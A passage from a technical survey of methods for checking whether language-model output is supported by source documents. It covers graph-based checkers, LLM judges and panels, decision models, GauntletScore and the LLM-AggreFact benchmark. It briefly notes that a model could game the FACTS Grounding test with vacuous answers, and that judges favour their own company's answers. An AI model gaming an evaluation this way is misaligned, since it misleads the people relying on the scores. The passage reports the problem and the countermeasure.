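The number of calls also doesn't account for how much computation each one needs. GraphCheck's single call took 0.68 seconds, while MiniCheck took 0.01 seconds per claim because its model is much smaller. Even excluding extraction time, GraphCheck was about 70 times slower.

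Extraction is expensive because the model has to write out the graph. At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, reading a 650-token document costs about 0.65 cents, and writing 400 tokens of triples costs 2 cents. A system can reuse the source's graph for every claim about that source, so the cost per claim falls as the number of claims grows. A small extraction model would be much cheaper, but it may leave out facts that the checker needs.

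### What triples leave out

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the source is about a cancelled exam. Llama 8B extracted triples from the source that omitted the day, Saturday, and the reason for the cancellation. GraphCheck then gave the wrong verdict, although it also had the full text. It gave the right verdict with triples from three larger models. Leaving "Saturday" out of the *claim's* graph did little harm, apparently because the model could easily read the short claim.

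The example suggests that an incomplete graph can be worse than no graph. If the source's graph omits a detail that the claim's graph contains, that detail looks like an unsupported addition. Chen and colleagues think the model relies more on the graph when the document is long, which is also when extraction is most likely to miss something.

GraphCheck's extraction prompt can cause the opposite error. It requires every entity in the text to appear in the graph, and if the text states no relation between two entities, the model must invent a generic one such as "related to". In the version of the report where Ravel bought Dunmore, the extractor might therefore add (Ravel, related to, Oldine), which would partly restore the false link that the checker is supposed to detect.

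Triples also drop the conditions attached to a fact. One source in GraphCheck's test data reports that 19 percent of patients seeking or having weight-loss surgery had depression. The extracted triple is (Depression, has prevalence of, 19%), which could just as well describe the whole population. In one of the published training samples, a claim about the long jumper Neville Price has the graph of a claim about Greenland's national anthem, though that may be only a slip in preparing the figure.

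Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, measured how much this kind of loss matters. They trained the same small model twice to recognize entailment, once on ordinary text and once on triples alone. The task has three labels, so random guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time.

| Test | Text | Triples only | Difference |
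|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 91.6% | 89.7% | −1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | −13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | −11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | −9.0 |

Captions describe one visible scene, and triples capture most of it. ANLI pairs passages of several sentences with statements that people wrote to fool a model, and these statements often depend on a date, a number or a comparison. In the triples, "since 1953" and "in 1953" look the same. There is no relation for "taller than" or "at least three", and the "may" in "X may Y" is dropped. If the extractor resolves a pronoun wrongly, the model can't correct the error because it doesn't see the text. Adding 600,000 training pairs barely helped, so the main problem was probably the missing information.

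These triples could use only 28 types of relation. GraphEval and GraphCheck let the extractor word relations freely, so they should lose less information. GraphCheck also keeps the original text, which is the safer design. But Boufouss and colleagues found that adding triples to the text raised accuracy on captions only from 91.6 to 92.1 percent. Both versions of their model had training, so this comparison is fairer than the one between GraphCheck and plain Llama. But half a point is within the variation between training runs, and captions have few distant facts to connect. Boufouss and colleagues didn't test the combination on ANLI.

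*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph only to decide how closely to check a sentence. The graph links pairs of things that the sentence connects, but doesn't record how they are related. If the graph has separate pieces, or if any two things in it are more than three steps apart, the system checks each connection. Otherwise it checks the sentence as a whole. The model always gets the full sentence, so details such as a "may" or a date aren't lost.

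This routing reduced the share of sentences that got the closer check from 59 to 21 percent without lowering balanced accuracy. But choosing sentences by the graph's shape was only slightly better than using simpler rules. When Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences for closer checking under every rule, balanced accuracy was 66.1 percent with the graph and between 65.1 and 65.7 percent when they chose sentences at random, by length or by the number of things mentioned. Their evidence came from web searches, so the figures may differ for a fixed source.

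### Graphs that keep dates and conditions

A graph can also hold more than plain triples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, attach qualifiers such as time, place and purpose to each fact. The sale of Oldine becomes

(Ravel, bought, Oldine; date: March 2019)

The HRKG-HD method gives each fact its own node and connects that node to the entities and qualifiers the fact mentions, so two facts can be neighbours because they share a date or a place.

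HRKG-HD compares a language model's answers with each other instead of with a source document. It has the same model answer a prompt six times, builds a graph of each answer and compares the first with the other five. If the first answer dates the sale to 2019 and the others to 2016, 2021 and 2018, the date is probably a guess. When a fact has no counterpart in the other answers, a language model checks it separately. A mistake that the model makes every time would pass the comparison, and so would a true statement that contradicts the user's document. A checker could build the same kind of graph from a source, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

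They also built a benchmark, LHD, from 300 encyclopedia-style articles written by a language model, averaging 644 tokens. In 60 percent of the benchmark's errors, the false fact is at least three steps in the graph from the facts needed to recognize it. On these errors, HRKG-HD had an F1 score of 77.5 percent, while GCA, the plain-triple method from *Zero-Resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-Based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, scored 67.2. The two methods tied on errors that didn't depend on other facts. Removing the qualifiers from HRKG-HD lowered its F1 on whole articles from 66.1 to 56.8.

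The scores are hard to trust, which weakens these results as evidence for richer graphs. Li and colleagues report that 91 percent of the sentences in LHD are false, and they count an article as faulty if it contains any false sentence. A checker that flagged every article would therefore be right at least nine times in ten, but HRKG-HD was right on only 68 percent of articles. It is also puzzling that replacing HRKG-HD's untrained graph network with a simpler network lowered F1 on LHD by 18 points.

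### Filling in the unnamed links

A second method called GraphCheck, which Jeon and Lee (2025), in *GraphCheck*, developed separately, deals directly with the problem in the Tarvex claim. It makes a graph of the claim only and uses a placeholder for anything the claim doesn't name:

(X, makes, Tarvex)

(Ravel, bought in 2019, X)

The system searches for documents about X, and a language model fills in the name. If it fills in "Oldine", the system checks "Oldine makes Tarvex" and "Ravel bought Oldine in 2019" separately. If Ravel bought Dunmore instead, the second statement fails. Filling in "Dunmore" would make the first one fail. Unlike the pairwise methods, this approach gives the right verdict in both versions of the report, provided the search finds the evidence and the model reads it correctly.

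When a claim leaves several things unnamed, the order of identifying them matters. In one of Jeon and Lee's examples, the claim is that a musician in Tall Birds is a percussionist for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. Starting with the musician led to the wrong person, but starting with the band worked because the town is a better search term than "Tall Birds". The band's name then helped to identify the musician.

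The system can't determine the best order beforehand, so it tries up to five and accepts the claim if every triple passes in at least one of them. More attempts make the system less likely to reject a sound claim because of one bad guess, but they also give a false claim more chances to pass. If each attempt wrongly accepted a false claim 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would accept it 23 percent of the time. More attempts also require more calls. Over five attempts, a claim with three unnamed things and four triples can need 35 calls to fill in names and check triples, plus one to build the graph.

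Jeon and Lee report results by number of hops, using HoVer. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The model received all the articles needed to check the claim in the first three rows, and only what a search found in the others.

| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all needed articles | 77.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Graph, one order, all needed articles | 78.4 | 67.8 | 64.3 |
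| Graph, up to five orders, all needed articles | 78.5 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| Whole claim, search only | 73.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Graph, up to five orders, search only | 73.4 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Whole claim first, then graph, search only | 73.7 | 65.0 | 63.1 |

With all the articles available, the graph method's advantage over checking the whole claim at once grows from 0.9 points at two hops to 3.4 at four, as expected if the graph helps to follow longer chains. Part of this advantage may come from GPT-4o, which builds the graph, because the whole-claim check uses only a much smaller model. FOLK, which also uses GPT-4o to split the claim, scored 65.7 at four hops, only 0.9 points below the graph method.

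When the system has to find its own evidence, the graph method falls behind on four-hop claims. One missing article can lead the system to a wrong name, which misdirects later searches. Asking the model about the whole claim first, and using the graph only if the model rejects the claim, more than made up for this. But Jeon and Lee think the first step helps because the model fills gaps in the evidence from memory, and a system that checks whether a given source supports a claim shouldn't do that.

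Jeon and Lee also found that GPT-4o often built the graph wrongly, for example by using a placeholder for something the claim named. On EX-FEVER, a similar dataset whose claims closely follow the articles' wording, checking the whole claim against all the needed articles worked better than using the graph. It scored 89.0 versus 86.9 on two-hop claims and 84.8 versus 81.0 on three-hop claims.

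## Large models as checkers, alone and in panels

The simplest checker is a large model that is given the whole source document and the whole generated text and asked whether the document supports the text. This needs no chunks, triples or atomic facts, and one call is enough if both texts fit in the model's input.

Because the model has the entire document, it can connect facts that chunking separates, such as the two about Tarvex.

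A model that checks a whole summary at once can miss a single wrong detail among correct ones. Unless the prompt requires it, the model may never compare, for example, a dose in the summary's seventh sentence with the dose in the source report.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, measured how much the prompt matters. They used about 400 human-labeled answers that models had written from documents. Roughly one in seven contained something the document didn't support. One of their prompts has the judge think step by step and give a single verdict on the whole answer. Another has it label each sentence and quote the passage that supports it. The keep and catch rates below are calculated from the published error rates.

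| Judge | Keep rate, single verdict | Catch rate, single verdict | Keep rate, by sentence | Catch rate, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 27.4% | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.9% | 4.8% | 94.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 6.5% | 82.8% | 67.7% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 5 percent of the faulty answers with the first prompt and 44 percent with the second, while rejecting hardly any more sound ones. It was therefore already able to find many of the errors it missed with the first prompt. Claude mostly became stricter, and its balanced accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent. The second prompt also tells the judge to be very strict, which explains part of the change. When Jacovi and colleagues added an instruction to double-check, GPT-4o caught 82 percent of the faulty answers but accepted only 61 percent of the sound ones.

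A model that checks all the sentences in one call can still see the rest of the text, unlike one that checks each claim in a separate call. Tamber and colleagues compared whole-summary checks with checks of separately extracted claims on four datasets. GPT-4o averaged 77.4 percent balanced accuracy with the better of two whole-summary prompts and 73.0 percent on extracted claims. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the figures were 76.2 and 72.1. MiniCheck's RoBERTa version instead scored higher on claims, with 68.8 percent compared to 62.5 on whole summaries. The large models' prompts also differed between the two conditions, but the results fit the earlier evidence that splitting helps weak checkers most.

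### Asking for a list of errors

An editor can't tell what to correct from a verdict on a whole summary. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether large models can list the individual errors, a task called localization.

They describe each error in a plain sentence instead of highlighting words or marking atomic facts. In one of their examples, the source says the police investigated Philips and let it continue operating, but the summary says they ordered Amazon to stop. Two short descriptions can identify both errors, whereas marking "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" as unsupported leaves unclear whether the company or the order is wrong.

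Peisakhovsky and colleagues built FINAL, a benchmark of 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 contain errors. They started from DeFacto, an older dataset with human explanations of errors, and rewrote the explanations so that each described one error. They then had a language model suggest errors the annotators had missed and reviewed the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131. It also revealed errors in 128 of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled clean, so people reading without help had also missed many errors. Two people who annotated the same 150 examples agreed on 88 percent of the decisions.

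GPT-4o scores each model by matching the model's list of errors against the annotators' list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models, with an F1 of 0.67. It found 67 percent of the errors, and 66 percent of the errors it reported were real. GPT-4o scored 0.59, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.57 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.56. All four models are old, and newer ones probably do better.

These scores come from a single prompt that asked the model to reason and then list every error. A pipeline modelled on FActScore, in which the same models split the summary into atomic facts and checked each one, averaged 0.55, against 0.60 for the single prompt. Asking first whether the summary had any errors, and for a list only if the answer was yes, averaged 0.54, as the models reported no errors in many summaries where they found some when asked for a list. Asking for the list and treating any listed error as a failure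 may therefore work better even when only a yes-or-no verdict is needed.

The errors all four models missed most often were true details that were not in the source. For example, one source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that the models accepted such details because they had learned them in training. When they had people replace the true details GPT-4o had missed with similar false ones, such as another British city for London, GPT-4o caught 88 percent of the false details.

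Neither version of the detail is in the source, so a checker that relied only on the source would treat them alike. Rechecking the original wording might also have caught a few by chance, but hardly 88 percent. This is the same problem as in the "Paris" and "Berlin" example, except that it now occurs in the checker. Models know more facts as they become more capable, so there is no particular reason to expect this weakness to fade.

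The model most often raised false alarms when it missed an inference that the source plainly allowed, or when it reported something the summary had left out, although its instructions were to check only what the summary contained.

### Showing the judge labelled errors

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives the judge model examples from FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten labelled summaries each. To check one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge the article and the other nine summaries, with the faulty passages marked and classified as unwanted, benign or questionable.

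On FaithBench, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent when given examples. The best result without examples was 68.8 percent, also from o3-mini. With examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained an unwanted error and accepted 176 of the 203 clean ones. It was much less consistent on harmless additions, flagging 34 of 84.

The examples help partly because models tend to make mistakes about the same points in an article. If three earlier summaries confuse two ministers, the labels can help the judge catch the same mistake in a fourth. The labels also show the judge how these annotators distinguish errors from fair paraphrases, so some of the gain may come from closer agreement with them rather than better error detection.

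FaithJudge needs someone to label several summaries of the same document first. This works for a leaderboard, which can reuse its articles for every new model. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models ordered 6 of the 45 pairs differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard. But a doctor checking a summary of yesterday's trial report would have no labelled summaries of that report to show the judge.

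Tamber and colleagues also tried a panel. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models scored 80.7 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's 79.5. Adding o3-mini to the panel produced a score of 80.2, well below o3-mini alone, because the weaker models outvoted it too often.

### The panel in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding uses a panel for another reason. It ranks language models by how well they stick to a document, and the judges are themselves language models from the companies it ranks. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) describes the benchmark, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer in the first version, and a model's score was

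score = average over the judges of (answers the judge accepts / all answers)

The panel averages its judges' scores rather than having them vote on individual answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers about 3 percent higher than those of other models, and averaging spreads this advantage among the companies represented on the panel. It also evens out differences in strictness, which were large: on the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69 percent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o accepted 50 percent of them. But averaging can't correct for an error that all the judges miss.

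A model could score well on such a test by saying almost nothing. For example, one request asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. One answer says only that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges, which the report supports but which is useless to the reader. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request. In the first version of the test, an answer counted as inaccurate if all three judges decided it didn't, which lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percent.

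*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the requests but changes the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revises their prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared judges and prompts on 320 human-labelled answers. These counts follow from the rates they published.

| Judge | Sound answers accepted (of 252) | Faulty answers flagged (of 68) |
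|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 223 | 20 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 | 19 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 | 33 |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 caught no more faulty answers than GPT-4o. A small change in wording more than doubled the number it caught, but also made it reject 51 more sound answers. Its balanced accuracy still rose from 60 to 70 percent, so the new prompt did more than make it stricter. However, only 46 of the 115 answers it flagged with the new prompt were faulty.

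The new panel has no judge from Anthropic or xAI. If judges still favour their own company's answers by about 3 percent, averaging the two judges' scores gives Google's and OpenAI's models an advantage of one or two points over everyone else's. That is much smaller than many of the gaps in the ranking, but the first panel was set up to cancel this kind of bias.

### Models that return only a decision

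Most of these judges write an explanation and then a verdict. Decision models such as Jev, which TypeSafe launched on 15 September 2026, skip the explanation. According to Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), Jev can take several closed questions about a text at once, with answers that are yes or no, a choice from a list or a level on a scale, and it returns a probability for every possible answer. In one example, Jev assigned a customer's complaint about failed payouts to the billing team with a probability of 0.97 and gave a 0.07 probability that the customer wanted a refund. It answered four questions in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write its answers.

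A decision model used as a checker receives the document, the claim and the question of whether the document supports the claim. Like HHEM and MiniCheck, it returns a score without generating text. Those two were trained only for that question, while a decision model accepts any closed question, so a program can also ask whether the report gives a dizziness rate of 11 percent for the 40 mg group. According to do Rosario and Atef, the decision model's probability covers exactly the answers the question allows, whereas with an ordinary model one has to derive the probability from the words it produces.

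Several companies quickly followed TypeSafe with their own decision models. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, names Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, lists verification among the uses of Microsoft's model.

Rao notes that an ordinary model often writes out the reasoning behind its answer, while a decision model provides none. Working through a summary in writing, sentence by sentence, made the judges in FACTS Grounding much better at catching errors. A decision model can't do this, so a program has to divide up the text and ask the questions.

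### GauntletScore's readers and rule

Hobbs and Hinson built GauntletScore around such a program. It puts questions to three models from different companies, which they call readers. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a slower and more expensive general model. A claim goes through these steps:

1. A fast reader works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. GauntletScore puts each part of the claim to the readers as a closed question.
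3. It stores every answer with the reader's name, the source and the strength of the answer.
4. A fixed rule combines the answers into a probability for the claim, which holds only if its parts hold.
5. Reader C checks the claim too, unless A and B have both accepted it with high confidence. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

The rule in the fourth step is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from an initial probability and updates it with each answer. The likelihood ratio of an answer is

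ratio = chance of this answer if the claim is supported / chance of it if the claim is unsupported

GauntletScore starts at even odds, or 1, and multiplies:

odds = 1 × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

As an invented example, suppose a claim starts at even odds and a "yes" from either of two readers has a likelihood ratio of 5. Two "yes" answers give odds of 25 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. A "yes" from one reader and a "no" with a ratio of 1/5 from the other would cancel out and leave a probability of 0.5. But GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it, so it ignores the lone "no" and the probability is 0.83. It also caps each ratio so that one very confident reader can't decide the result alone, and it counts evidence with a shared origin only once. In the benchmark, a claim passes only at the top level, "Confirmed", so 0.83 might not be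 enough.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the readers make their mistakes independently. If both tend to misread the same sentences, a second "yes" adds much less than a factor of 5.

Hobbs and Hinson ran the system once on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, after finalizing every rule. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5 percent, compared with 77.9 for Reader A alone and 77.3 for Reader B alone. The leads of 1.7 and 2.2 points are larger than the sampling error. They tested Reader C alone on only 2,992 of the claims, so the table compares the system and all three readers on that sample.

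| Checker | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

GauntletScore scored 0.4 points higher than Reader C, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so the three readers together were not measurably more accurate than the best of them asked once. GauntletScore also saved little of the cost of running Reader C, which still had to check most of the claims. Unlike Reader C alone, GauntletScore records which part of a claim failed and which reader objected.

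The lead over the two decision models grows with the length of the source document.

| Words in the source | Claims | Lead over Reader A | Lead over Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |

Part of this trend probably comes from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which pair long articles with several sentences of text. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims there and Reader A caught 21, which gave GauntletScore a lead of 9.3 points in balanced accuracy. Each figure in the table averages eight or nine datasets, so a lead of that size on one of them would add about a point. Because the set has so few unsupported claims, GauntletScore's true score on it could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 83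 percent. On the sampled summaries, Reader C alone scored 75.0 percent and GauntletScore scored 77.1, so much of the gain may come from having a stronger model read the article.

GauntletScore trailed Reader A by the most on WiCE's Wikipedia sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 81.9 percent against 85.8. It accepted 71 percent of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88 percent. AI agents reviewed 30 of GauntletScore's errors and attributed most of them to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or not confirming a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Their review was again unchecked, but the explanation fits the design, since a long sentence with many parts has many chances to fail.

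On WiCE, GauntletScore rejected about 19 more supported claims than Reader A but caught about 23 more unsupported ones. It was right slightly more often overall but scored almost four points lower. WiCE has only 111 supported claims and 247 unsupported ones, so each supported claim counts more toward the score.

One of its fixed rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Each count is just under half a percent of all claims of that kind, so the rule gained about as much as it lost on the pooled claims.

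Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its prompts, its thresholds and the names of the readers secret, so nobody else can rerun the test. But they have published the verdict on every claim, which lets others check the score.

### More roles, more readings or a larger model

Hobbs and Hinson didn't compare GauntletScore with simpler methods that cost the same, such as asking Reader C several times, so their results don't show whether its structure is worth the money. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison with smaller open models.

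One study compared methods on 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of professional fact-checks, and gave every method the same evidence for each claim. This evidence was the annotators' notes on the claim mixed with notes about other claims, and no method could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

In the method with several roles, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger propose quotations for and against the claim. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each one without being told which side it is meant to help, and a quotation counts only if the auditor reads it the same way as the model that proposed it. The program derives the verdict from the remaining quotations. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information". In the table, a decided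 verdict is any verdict except "not enough information". All the models in the table are versions of Qwen 3.5.

| Method | Correct (of 300) | Decided verdicts | Share of those correct | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| 27B model, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| 9B model, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |

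Asking the small model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, increased the number of claims judged correctly by ten. Letting the Tribunal overrule the small model whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict increased it by nine, at a similar cost. The Tribunal alone did worse than one plain reading because it abstained on almost half the claims. It judged between 153 and 164 claims correctly across all assignments of models to roles.

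The larger model did as well as the small one on refuted claims but, surprisingly, accepted only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with the small model's 72. One supported claim names two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The small model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The larger model labelled it "not enough information", which is defensible under the strict definition of support.

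This doesn't mean that small models are better checkers in general. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the small model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and switched off reasoning. None of the models was close to the strongest available. A prompt written for the larger model might have closed the gap, much as new wording changed GPT-5's verdicts in FACTS Grounding.

A finding about shared errors matters more for panels. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how far two models' mistakes coincide with

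κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would be. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they make mistakes on the same claims. κ was 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen and 0.78 between the larger Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The larger Qwen and Gemma both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

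FACTS Grounding and GauntletScore both use judges from different companies. That may reduce favouritism, but on this evidence it doesn't make the judges' mistakes independent. If the mistakes of GauntletScore's readers overlap to the same degree, its formula gives too much weight to agreement between two of them. In the Tribunal, the most useful second opinion came from a less cautious model. Using the small model as auditor raised the cautious 27B model's correct verdicts from 156 to 186, the same number the small model got when asked once.

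Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the notes relevant to each claim, leaving only notes about other claims. The small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal on 38, all supported by genuine quotations. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both sides quoted a note on an unrelated news story, which mentioned a prank website called React 365. The auditor agreed that the note showed the claim came from a prank site, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted.

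## How checkers are tested and what their scores mean

Developers mostly compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of claims that people had already labelled against source documents. The table uses figures from Hobbs and Hinson. Its last column gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of the five best published systems as of mid-November 2026.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Supported | Unsupported | Five best systems |
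|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers, descriptions of data | 15,102 | 1,269 | 87.0–90.5 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 | 59.0–60.6 |
| LFQA | Long answers | 1,121 | 790 | 87.9–89.2 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 400 | 1,310 | 89.0–91.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT's answers | 376 | 1,190 | 77.0–80.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 789 | 299 | 75.8–78.6 |
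| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 | 79.9–83.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 501 | 57 | 63.9–67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 | 75.5–78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 111 | 247 | 82.7–87.1 |

The eleven datasets contain 29,320 test claims. The headline score is the unweighted average of their balanced accuracies, so RAGTruth, which has more than half of the claims, counts only as much as WiCE with its 358.

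The five leaders are all decision models. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max averages 79.5 percent, Cloudflare's Clef 79.0, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev 78.7 each, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra 78.5. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 for their GauntletScore, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 78.47 to 80.53. That interval includes all five leaders' averages, so their order means little. Scores differ much more between datasets than between leaders. Every leader scores about 60 on ExpertQA, not far above guessing, and about 90 on REVEAL.

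Scores have also risen slowly. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 75.3 percent on the ten datasets then in the benchmark, which did not include RAGTruth. Nimble-v4-max averages about 78 on the same ten. GPT-4's score of 66.7 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries would still be among the highest today. Language models improved a great deal in those two years, so something other than the checkers may be holding the scores down.

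### What the average hides

AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them changes the catch rate by 1/57 and balanced accuracy by half that, or almost 0.9 points. That moves the eleven-dataset average by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max.

A bigger problem for anyone choosing a checker is that balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of its flags are correct. This share is the checker's precision. With S supported and U unsupported claims,

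precision = (catch rate × U) / (catch rate × U + (1 − keep rate) × S)

The next table shows this calculation for RAGTruth, using the rates that Hobbs and Hinson published for GauntletScore and for Reader A, one of its component models.

| | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 84.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 1,152 | 2,280 | 34% |
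| Reader A | 92.7% | 78.9% | 85.8% | 1,001 | 1,102 | 48% |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but only one in three of its flags is correct, compared with nearly one in two for Reader A. It catches 151 more errors and raises 1,178 more false alarms, about eight for each extra error. The people who reviewed MiniCheck's training data took about 100 seconds per claim. At that pace, an editor would need 37 hours to check the extra flags, or 15 minutes for each extra error found. That may be worthwhile for a drug label, but probably isn't for a morning news digest.

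Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. On REVEAL, where three-quarters of the claims are unsupported, about 99 percent of GauntletScore's flags are correct.

Balanced accuracy also weights missed errors against false alarms according to how common errors are in the dataset, not by a deliberate choice. On RAGTruth, where errors are rare, one missed error counts as much as twelve false alarms. On REVEAL, one missed error counts only about a third as much as a false alarm. The headline score averages over these different weightings, and a user's own weighting may match none of them.

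Two checkers can also get the same score while making different mistakes. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five checkers on the benchmark's validation claims. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and caught 53 percent of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were nearly reversed.

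They then divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that either one flagged. The result was below one half on five of the benchmark's 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth's four parts separately), so two editors, each using one of the checkers, would spend much of their time on different sentences.

Such differences matter when a checker estimates how often a language model makes errors. On the interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and MiniCheck's RoBERTa version overestimated it by 11.2 points, although their balanced accuracies were the same. For whole summaries, which count as faulty if any sentence is faulty, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. Rankings were more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26 percent of the pairs of language models it compared, but it never ranked a significantly worse model above a better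 one. Its mistakes were all cases where it found a significant difference and people's labels showed none, or the reverse.

Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers rely on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that had the most word pairs in common with the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when those claims heavily paraphrased the source.

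### Thresholds, public labels and short documents

Systems on LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard are run without examples or tuning for each dataset. Papers often also report scores with tuned thresholds, and the two kinds of score shouldn't be ranked together. Tuning added 1.6 points to the score of FactCG's DeBERTa version, more than the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked published systems. Tuning on the test claims themselves can also inflate a system's score, as it did for the cascade of Jev and Astra.

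The best threshold also depends on the purpose. Godbole and Jia tuned Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one language model's output and used it to estimate the error rates of five others. The figures are the average error of those estimates, in percentage points, on two parts of RAGTruth.

| Threshold | News summaries | Answers to web searches |
|---|---|---|
| Left at 0.5 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Tuned to match the true error rate | 1.9 | 3.4 |
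| Tuned for balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 20.2 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse, probably because a false alarm lowers balanced accuracy only slightly when errors are rare. The threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy is therefore strict, and the extra false alarms inflate the estimated error rate.

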